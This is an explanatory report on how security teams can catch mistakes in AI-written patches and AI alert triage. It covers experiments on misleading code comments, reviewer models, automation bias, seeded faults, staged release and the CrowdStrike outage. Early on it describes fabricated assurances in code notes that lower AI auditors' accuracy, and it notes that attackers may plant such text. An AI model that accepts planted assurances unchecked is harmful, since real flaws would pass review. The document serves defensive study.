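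Some notes were true and others were fabricated. A false assurance might cite line 12 as the check on a value when line 12 only returns an error code, so a model that read the line could see the mistake. A false alarm was a note that a check was missing when it was there. The researchers ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies.

True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The researchers then tested seven more models, and four of them did significantly worse with false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven models. The DeepSeek chat model even cleared more repaired functions with a false alarm (79%) than with true notes (67%),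 apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it then found.

In an ordinary audit, the chat model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it directly to verify each note, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but it seldom tried to verify one unless asked. Part of the gap may exist because showing that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that exists.

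Some models only seemed immune to false assurances. Alibaba's Qwen-plus lost 1 point to them at first, but it was flagging 77% of all functions as vulnerable, which left little room for an assurance to change its verdicts. It lost 11 points in a later sample. A team that tests whether an AI reviewer resists bad advice should therefore also count how many safe functions the reviewer clears.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised the chat model's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% in the first sample. In a fresh sample, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a gain that chance could explain. For the first sample, the researchers had picked the best of four presentations using the same functions they scored it on, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not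 help either, even though the line contradicted the false note.

Making verification a separate task worked better. The model checked every note against the code in one call, then audited the function in a second call, using the notes that passed and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised the chat model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Both calls used the same model, so the improvement did not depend on a second model with different weaknesses.

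The 12-point gain probably overstates the practical benefit. False assurances had lowered the chat model's performance by only about 6 points in that sample, so verification did more than undo the damage. One likely reason is that the researchers had placed the fabricated assurances where the flaws were, so the model could use the list of contradicted notes to locate the flaws. The study also does not show how often real analysers give false assurances.

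The finding still matters for patches, because an agent's explanation of its own patch is mostly assurances, such as "the length is now checked before the copy". A team could have a separate model call check each one against the code before any reviewer reads it. Attackers may also try to mislead AI reviewers, which is another reason to verify such text first.

### Does a fresh context help?

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested what happens when an AI reviews a verdict on an alert. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs through a working SIEM, and the AI has to decide what to search for. The main test had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. All five standard approaches used GPT-4.1, and the best missed 40.4% of the attacks.

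In two of the approaches, the model reviewed its own decision in the same conversation and introduced more errors than it fixed. One review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 but overturned 132. In the first approach, the model made 74 of the 95 changes without seeing any new log record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read.

The five approaches also missed many of the same attacks. All five missed 26 of the 225, when about nine would be expected if their misses were independent. At least one approach flagged each of the other 199, while the best approach alone flagged 134. But a SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five flagged it would also have had 143 false alarms, compared with one from the best approach.

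The researchers then built AIDA, in which one model plays three roles. An investigator searches the logs and commits to a verdict. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for errors and gaps. A judge decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attacks, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

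The detailed results suggest that the fall from 40.4% to 3.1% came mainly from how the investigator worked, rather than from the independent review. The judge changed 31 verdicts, all on harmless alerts that the investigator had wanted to escalate. The review caught no attacks that the investigator had missed, and no challenge led to another search. On a subset with 54 attacks, the investigator working alone found 50, as many as the full system. The investigator's instructions described dismissal as the riskier decision and warned that an empty search does not show that an alert is harmless. It also made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

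The review was still useful. The 31 false escalations would have taken analysts about five hours at ten minutes each, and running the whole of AIDA on all 1,247 alerts cost roughly $136. The judge also overturned no correct verdicts, unlike the two same-conversation reviews. However, AIDA also differed from those reviews in its roles and rules of evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using separate contexts.

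The main test was also easy in one respect, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have raised no false alarms and caught two more attacks than AIDA, which caught 218.

In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20. For the other attack, the investigator searched for a web path that appeared only once in the logs, found only the original alert, and dismissed it. The challenger and the judge had only that evidence and both agreed with the dismissal, since a fresh context doesn't help when the relevant log entries haven't been retrieved.

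### Does a different model help?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection and recommends a panel of reviewers that may use different models. It concedes that a model family may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to introduce.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ways of finding 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of Claude did not do significantly better than the session that had written the material. Two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest rival model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A small, cheap rival model did no better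 than Claude. Song discloses that the records of Claude's reviews lack the model's original output, which makes the comparisons with Claude less reliable.

The importance of ability is clearer in an experiment by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Two models wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but could not run it. The table gives the share of final solutions that worked:

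| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review brought GPT-5.5's solutions almost up to the level that Claude reached alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 failures but broke 13 solutions that had worked. These were contest problems, not security patches, but a team that lets a weaker model edit a stronger model's patches risks breaking working ones too. A reviewer that can only raise objections would do less damage.

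Choosing among finished patches also avoids that risk. In an experiment, Team Atlanta gave an AI selector patches that several agents had written for the same crash, all of which had passed the automatic checks. The team told it that some might still be wrong and had it pick one. On flaws where at least one agent's patch was wrong, the selector matched or beat the best single agent for every group size from three to ten. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without a reliable gain. Team Atlanta suggests that comparing patches helps because one that cleanly fixes the cause stands out beside one that only stops the crash.

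Each agent ran only once, so it is uncertain whether three candidates are better than four or five. The selector also had no option to reject every patch, which matters for hard flaws such as the PatchBench tasks that every agent failed, where there was no good patch to pick. Picking the best of several patches may also be easier than judging one on its own, since the models that graded patches in 1Password's study matched human review only about two-thirds of the time.

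### A different method

The clearest measurements of how two methods complement each other come from people, in an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed. In it, 27 students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs by reading the code, and 36 others did so by testing the programs. Each program contained eight planted faults. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. From such miss rates, the researchers calculated what share of the faults two checks would leave:

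| Two checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test the program | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads and one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reads and one tests, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the second program, the mixed pair did better than it would have if the two methods had missed faults independently, because the faults that were hard for readers were often easy for testers. A weaker checker can therefore be the better one to add. If the first checker misses 20% of flaws, adding one that independently misses 40% would leave 8% undetected. Adding one that also misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, would leave 12%.

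Checking an AI-generated defence by a different method usually means running a test. A second model that read only the earlier Suricata rule with the wrong port would have no reason to question it, whichever company had built the model. Looking up the gateway's settings or running a test attack would reveal the mistake. Fuzzing likewise reveals when a patch leaves other routes to a flaw open.

A team that can run one more check should therefore use it to gather new evidence first, through a test or a further search of the logs. A second model is a reasonable next choice if it is about as capable as the first and produces its answer before it is given the first one's. A fresh session of the same model with the same evidence is easy to run and may remove some false alarms, but neither Song's results nor AIDA's show that it finds many more flaws or attacks.

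A team can measure how often its own two checkers fail together by giving both the same 100 staged attacks. If each misses 20, including 12 that both miss, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. With so few attacks, the true share that both miss could be between about 7% and 20%. Even so, the team would see whether the second checker catches a useful number of the first one's misses or hardly any.

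## Which review practices counter overtrust?

An organisation that wants to catch more of an AI's mistakes can change how people review its work, for example by having them make their own decision before they see the AI's answer. It can also make the process depend less on people's attention, for example by releasing a patch to a few machines first. Nearly all the experiments on how people review were done outside security, with students, doctors or paid volunteers. The case for relying less on attention rests more on security incidents and arithmetic than on controlled trials.

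### Accountability

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulator made fewer automation-related errors if they were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The effect was harder to produce in professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant change in performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. But conscientiousness may explain both the feeling of accountability and the checking, so telling careless analysts that they are accountable might achieve little. An experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance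 on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects people who forecast product demand, but it runs until December 2027.

Paying people for correct answers can also make them check more. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) paid participants to solve mazes with an AI's help. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. This fits the earlier rule for when a check is worth the time.

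A SOC has to measure analysts' accuracy, for example with staged attacks and repeat reviews, before it can hold them accountable for accuracy instead of the number of alerts they close. When the AI closes alerts by itself, no analyst has made a decision, so the manager who allowed this should be accountable for the attacks it misses.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about it before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online volunteers, who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from pictures of meals. Some volunteers had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. One comparison group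 immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and another had no AI. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

The last column below follows from the other two:

| | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| AI with an explanation | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

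When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers. People working without the AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people under cognitive forcing also rejected some correct suggestions. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to have people decide first rather than impose a delay.

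Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss is a rough figure and could be due to chance. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if an error on those cases did at least about 13 times as much harm as an error on the rest. A missed attack can easily do more than 13 times as much harm as a wasted investigation, so forcing makes more sense for the AI's "harmless" verdicts than for its "malicious" ones.

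People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong. Volunteers who enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit more from forcing, but this depended on the measure. With forcing, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy mental effort became significantly better at also choosing its best replacement.

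Deciding first does not stop people from following a language model's bad advice. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some people saw the advice as it was, and others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as hints that left them to work out the answer. The table shows what people did on logic questions from a law-school admission test when the advice differed from their first answer:

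| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Hints only | 58% | 37% |

Everyone had committed to an answer before seeing advice, yet those who saw ordinary advice still followed it more than half the time when it was bad. Highlighting and hints reduced reliance on bad advice, but people seemed to follow good advice less often too. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, none of the designs significantly improved that balance, and hints nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice.

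The disclaimer's success conflicts with an older result. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to each of the computer's instructions had no effect, possibly because people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. Bo and colleagues asked each person only four questions, whereas an analyst might see the same disclaimer on hundreds of alerts a week.

Other tests of cognitive forcing also gave mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

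In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. People found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a team should not choose a review method based on which one its reviewers like. The evidence for the assumption questions is also inconsistent. People who answered them gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but in the adjusted analysis they had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who answered no questions.

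A theoretical argument for deciding before seeing the AI's output comes from safety engineering, where teams list the ways a machine could cause harm. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from an AI's list spends most of the time checking it, has trouble thinking of other kinds of hazard, and doubts any hazard the AI left out. Managers may also allow less time because the AI was so quick. In Siddique's model, these four effects multiply. If each cut the engineer's remaining ability by 20%, an engineer who would find 60% of the hazards alone would find only about 25% after reading the AI's list.

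Suppose the AI also finds 60%, and its misses are independent of the engineer's. Together they would find 70% if the engineer read the AI's list first and 84% if they worked separately. Both results beat the engineer's 60% alone. The 20% reductions are assumptions, and the 84% is optimistic because checkers tend to miss the same things. But the example shows why a team could benefit from an AI and still get less from it than it should.

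Analysts who decide before seeing the AI's answer have to spend time on the investigation the AI was supposed to save them. A SOC could reserve this practice for serious alerts and a sample of closed ones. For the rest, analysts could take a minute before reading the AI's summary to write down what evidence would reveal an attack, although none of these experiments tested such a short version.

### Explanations that make errors easy to see

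In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall when the answer was wrong. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, because following a marked path was much easier than solving the maze. It did not reduce over-reliance on small or medium mazes, which people could solve without much trouble.

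A route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation, although it contained the same information. When the route instead changed colour where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. The group was small, but over-reliance clearly depended on how easily people could see the mistake.

Language models usually explain themselves in fluent prose, which is closer to the list of directions than to the coloured line. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers. The answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

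| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with right answers but did not reduce agreement with wrong ones. Sources alone did both. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, agreement fell from 83.3% to 69.7%, so some people read closely enough to notice.

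Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with.

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that physicians accepted wrong answers more often when a citation supported those answers. This is probably because Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used real sources that tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the mistake.

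For a SOC, the equivalent of the coloured line would be a display that makes gaps in the investigation obvious. It could mark every search that returned no records, show the dates and machines each search covered, and list the logs the AI did not open. An analyst could quickly spot a search of the wrong week, whereas a written explanation of why the alert is harmless might omit the dates.

### Training on the aid's failures

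In Skitka's experiment, telling students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A separate group, told only that they must verify the computer's instructions, averaged 3.3 commission errors out of six, not significantly different from the 3.8 after ordinary training. The order to "always verify AI output" in many company policies may therefore have little effect by itself.

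Seeing an aid fail seems to reduce overtrust more than being warned that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some of 24 volunteers see an aid make mistakes while they learned to run a simulated process plant. These volunteers later checked more of the information behind the aid's recommendations than the others, who had only been told it could fail. Some complacency remained, and the study was small.

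General courses about AI do not make people immune to overtrust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Physicians who received deliberately wrong advice on three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The difference also overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because it includes the benefit the other group got from good advice.

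A warning about a particular answer may do more to counter overtrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians trained in AI, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

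The traffic light gave the physicians new information about which answers were wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that they reviewed more carefully. The improvement might also be smaller in practice. Other models may easily spot errors planted by researchers, but the evidence on AI reviewers suggests they may share mistakes the first model made by itself. A green light on such a mistake could increase overtrust.

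A security team can give its reviewers relevant experience with little effort by keeping a record of its own AI's mistakes for training. New staff could judge ten old cases, including several wrong patches and wrongly closed alerts, and then learn what happened. To address omission errors, the cases should include attacks that the AI's summary left out.

### Checks that run the code, and limits on volume

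Attacking a patched program can expose a faulty patch even if the reviewer is tired. Automatically generated attacks exposed faulty patches in PatchBench. A staged attack tests a detection rule in the same way.

Automated checks work best when success and failure are obvious. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a Mandiant guide, recommends that companies reserve intensive AI audits for important code where a test gives a clear result, such as a crash. If code lets the wrong person approve a payment, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows the company's rules can recognise the problem. Automated checks should therefore free reviewers' time for such problems.

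People also need enough time to review each item. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security firm SRLabs, cites a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. In the survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Evidently, many of them rely on AI too much even though they don't overtrust it.

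SRLabs recommends limiting how many findings an AI can raise about each proposed code change and removing duplicates. Before anyone works on a finding, the AI should supply a small program that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument that an attacker could reach the faulty code. For changes to logins, permissions or payments, SRLabs also recommends a test that the program refuses a forbidden action, and a reviewer who can explain the change without the tool's output. This advice comes from SRLabs' own audits, and the firm did not measure its effect.

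Some older evidence supports keeping changes small. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers caught fewer defects per line in larger changes. It therefore advised reviewers to read no more than 400 lines at a time. The study was observational, so other differences between large and small changes may explain part of the result.

The time a good review takes limits how many AI-generated patches a team can handle. A team with five hours of review time a day can review three patches if each needs 100 minutes. If the AI produces 15 a day, reviewing them all leaves only 20 minutes for each. The team can instead review three properly and either queue the other 12, with the most dangerous flaws first, or merge them after a quick look. A queue leaves flaws open, but the team knows which ones.

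### Seeding known faults

SOCs could copy a practice from airport security, where software occasionally inserts a fake image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener flags or misses the image, the software reveals that it was fake. Screeners therefore get feedback that they would almost never get from real threats, which are extremely rare.

Adding staged attacks to the closed alerts that analysts re-examine also makes threats less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Threats are even rarer among closed alerts, so staged attacks might help analysts find real ones. This benefit is inferred from visual searches, and reading logs is a different task.

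A team can also use seeded flaws to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose it seeds a program with 20 flaws, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with six real flaws. The reviewer found 75% of the seeded flaws, so they probably found about 75% of the real ones too. That would put the real total at about eight, with two still undiscovered. This works only if the seeded flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, the team will overestimate the reviewer's detection rate and underestimate how many real flaws remain.

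A SOC can seed its alerts by running harmless simulated attacks, which tests the AI and the analysts together. Someone outside the shift has to know which attacks are simulated, so that analysts do not shut down a server over one or dismiss a real attack as a drill. The team can also put a known bad patch into the review queue, provided that software blocks its release even if the reviewer approves it.

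### Re-examining closed alerts

Random re-review is the most direct way to look for attacks that an AI has closed, but a clean result proves less than it seems to. Suppose an analyst re-examines 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no attack. If a share *p* of all closed alerts were attacks, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. If a sample of a different size also turns up no attacks, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of alerts examined.

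In the example SOC, the AI closed 7,265 alerts, so a 1% bound allows for about 72 missed attacks. The SOC received only 100 attacks in total, so the result would be compatible with an AI that missed most of them. The 1% bound also holds only if the analyst recognises every attack when re-examining it. If the analyst would recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 2%, or 145 alerts, which is more than the total number of attacks.

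A sample with no missed attacks makes a very bad tool less likely, but it cannot show that a tool is good. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain no missed attacks 88% of the time with the good AI, which missed three, and 12% of the time with the poor one, which missed 50. To rule out four or more missed attacks with 95% confidence, the SOC would have to re-examine about 3,800 of its closed alerts, or 53%. At ten minutes each, this would take more than 600 hours.

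The SOC can learn more by sampling the alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the closed alerts involve administrator accounts or critical servers. If reviewers found no missed attacks in a sample of 300 from that group, they could rule out nine or more in the whole group. That result would not apply to the other 6,265 alerts, so the SOC should keep reviewing a smaller random sample of those in case attackers move to accounts that nobody considers important.

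Staging attacks is a much more efficient way to measure the miss rate than random re-review, because every staged attack tests whether the AI recognises an attack, whereas almost all closed alerts are harmless. If the SOC stages 30 attacks and the AI closes none, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. That would be at most about ten misses in 100 similar real attacks, compared with the 72 that the sample of 300 could not rule out. But staged attacks only cover what the SOC thought of. Random re-review can turn up something nobody expected, so a SOC needs both.

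### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. AI did not cause the outage, but the incident shows what can happen when a company sends a defensive update to every customer at once.

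According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update used a type of detection content with 21 input fields, but the Falcon software supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates of this type worked because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never read it. The July update was the first that required Falcon to read that field. Falcon read past the end of its list, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the computer crashed. An automatic validator had approved the update because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

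CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started and could not reliably download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one in a thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. It has since introduced staged release for this kind of update.

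The outage also shows that a rollback must not depend on anything the change might break. Before releasing an AI-written patch, a team should test the rollback, including on a machine that no longer starts.

Staged rollout does little to catch silent failures. A detection rule that watches the wrong port, or a patch that leaves the flaw open, causes no visible trouble on the first hundred machines or on the next ten thousand. The team should therefore run a test attack during the first stage as well as watch for crashes.

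Delay also carries a risk, because machines in the later stages stay vulnerable. Czarniak cites Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability is now −7 days, meaning attackers begin, on average, a week before a patch exists. Suppose a patch for 10,000 computers has a 1% chance of breaking them all, and each broken computer would require two hours of work. Releasing the patch everywhere at once would create an expected 200 hours of work. Trying it on 100 computers for a day first would reduce that to two hours.

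If an attack on the other computers would mean 20,000 lost hours and has a 0.1% chance of happening that day, the expected loss from the delay is 20 hours, so staging is clearly worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 2%, the expected loss from a day's delay is about 400 hours, more than staging saves. With a four-hour first stage, the expected loss would be about 67 hours, and staging would still make sense if a crash would show up that soon.

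### What guidance and the law require

The Open Source Security Foundation's guide advises developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write a lot of straightforward code but struggle with complex situations and local context. The guide warns of the same kinds of faulty fixes that the patch studies found and separately advises on how to verify fixes. It is voluntary guidance from an industry foundation.

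Mandiant's advice, which is also voluntary, focuses more on limiting what an AI can do. Czarniak wants AI to speed up triage and recommend actions, but wants only well-defined workflows that the organisation has already tested to carry them out. Each AI agent should have its own account, tied to a responsible person, with short-lived access to only the code under review. These limits reduce the damage from a wrong verdict or a hijacked agent even if nobody notices the mistake, but they are not evidence that the responsible person checked anything.

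Government guidance is more general and leaves each organisation to decide how many closed alerts to re-examine and what miss rate to accept. The *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US standards agency NIST lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of generative AI, and NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile* (2025) includes a section on using AI for cyber defence. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in other countries published principles for AI in industrial control systems, including human oversight and ways to fail safely.

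Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

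Most AI tools for alert triage and patching probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the Act does not list cybersecurity itself as a high-risk use. It does list safety components of critical infrastructure, but under its recitals, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool might still fall within the Act if it has another purpose, such as monitoring and evaluating employees' behavior at work.

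The Act originally applied Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Under a postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025, that date becomes 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### A procedure for reviewing a patch

The two procedures below combine the practices with the best support. Nobody has tested either combination as a whole. For a patch that an AI has written, the team could proceed as follows:

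1. **Choose an independent reviewer.** The person who told the AI what caused the flaw should not be the one who approves the patch.
2. **Run the automatic checks.** The team builds the program, runs its tests, replays the proof of concept and tries related attacks. A patch that fails goes back to the AI before it takes up the reviewer's time.
3. **Write down the cause first.** Before opening the patch, the reviewer reads the bug report and the original code, then notes the likely cause and where else the same mistake could occur. A time limit of 20 minutes keeps this affordable.
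4. **Read the change before the AI's explanation.** If the patch changes a different place from the one in the notes, the reviewer finds out why. The AI may be right, but it may also have treated the symptom.
5. **Add a test.** The reviewer writes one attack that would still succeed if the cause remained, and one ordinary use that the patch must not break.
6. **Explain the change.** The reviewer describes in two or three sentences why the flaw is gone, without using the AI's text. If the reviewer can't, the patch waits for someone who can, or the team splits it into smaller changes.
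7. **Release in stages.** The team installs the patch on a few machines, repeats the attacks there and confirms that the rollback works before it continues.

For the flaw in the image program, the note in step 3 might be "the program doesn't check the stated length, and the thumbnail code may not either". If the patch checks the length only in the main image code, the reviewer knows to test a thumbnail. Without the note, the reviewer would be more likely to look only at the lines the AI changed.

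If an attacker is already using the flaw, the team can release an imperfect patch that blocks the known attack. It should keep the ticket open and finish the review afterwards, so that nobody mistakes the temporary fix for a permanent one.

### A procedure for reviewing a closed alert

No SOC can give every closed alert a full review. For the ones it samples, it could do the following:

1. **Draw the sample at random.** Each week, software picks closed alerts, with a larger share from administrator accounts and critical servers. Analysts do not choose, because they would tend to pick alerts that look interesting.
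2. **Hide the AI's verdict.** The software mixes in staged attacks and some alerts that the AI escalated, and removes the AI's summary from all of them. The analyst then can't assume that every alert is harmless.
3. **Decide what an attack would look like.** The analyst writes down what evidence would show that the alert is real and which logs would contain it.
4. **Search again.** The analyst runs new searches instead of rereading the AI's results. If a search returns nothing, the analyst confirms that the log was recording at that time and that the same search can find a known event.
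5. **Record a verdict, then compare.** Only now does the analyst see the AI's verdict and evidence. A colleague settles any disagreement.
6. **Follow up every miss.** If the AI closed a real attack, the SOC responds to it, then reopens other alerts that the AI closed for the same reason.
7. **Keep two scores.** The SOC records how many staged attacks the AI closed and how many the analysts missed. It decides beforehand which result will take away the AI's permission to close a type of alert.

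Suppose the AI closed the earlier alert about logins from two countries because the second login came through the company's private network. Before searching, the analyst notes that a thief who used that network might change the account's mail settings or register a new phone for login codes. The analyst then searches the mail logs and finds a new rule that forwards messages to an outside address. The AI's explanation of the second login was correct, so an analyst who had only checked that explanation would have left the alert closed.

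## When does AI-assisted defence raise net security?

A team can review its AI's work carefully and still be worse off with the AI, or review it carelessly and be better off. Net security is the change in expected harm when a team adds AI, compared with what the same team would have done without it. It counts harm from attacks and harm from faulty defences, such as a patch that breaks a payment system:

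net security = (attack harm + defence harm) without AI − (attack harm + defence harm) with AI

AI-assisted defence raises net security if the organisation is safer with the AI than it would be without it on the same budget. The estimate with the AI should reflect how reviewers actually behave, including their tendency to trust the AI too much. If the team would otherwise have hired two more analysts, the estimate without the AI should include them. Few teams can spare a careful expert with plenty of time, so that is usually the wrong comparison.

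The two examples below use invented round numbers. They illustrate how the comparison works and do not estimate any real team's results.

### An example with alerts

A SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its analysts have time to read 400, which they pick at random, and they recognise 90% of the attacks they read. On average they read four attacks and catch 3.6.

The SOC then adds an AI that closes 90% of the harmless alerts but also 40% of the alerts for real attacks. Some of the triage tests described earlier found miss rates about that high. The AI leaves 99 harmless alerts and six attacks. The analysts can read all 105 and catch 5.4 attacks, 50% more than before.

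A SOC with enough analysts to read all 1,000 alerts would have caught nine attacks on its own, so the same AI would harm it. The break-even point is a capacity of 600 alerts a day:

| Alerts the analysts can read | Caught without AI | Caught if they read only what the AI leaves open | Caught if they also read closed alerts in the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 600 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
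| 1,000 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 |

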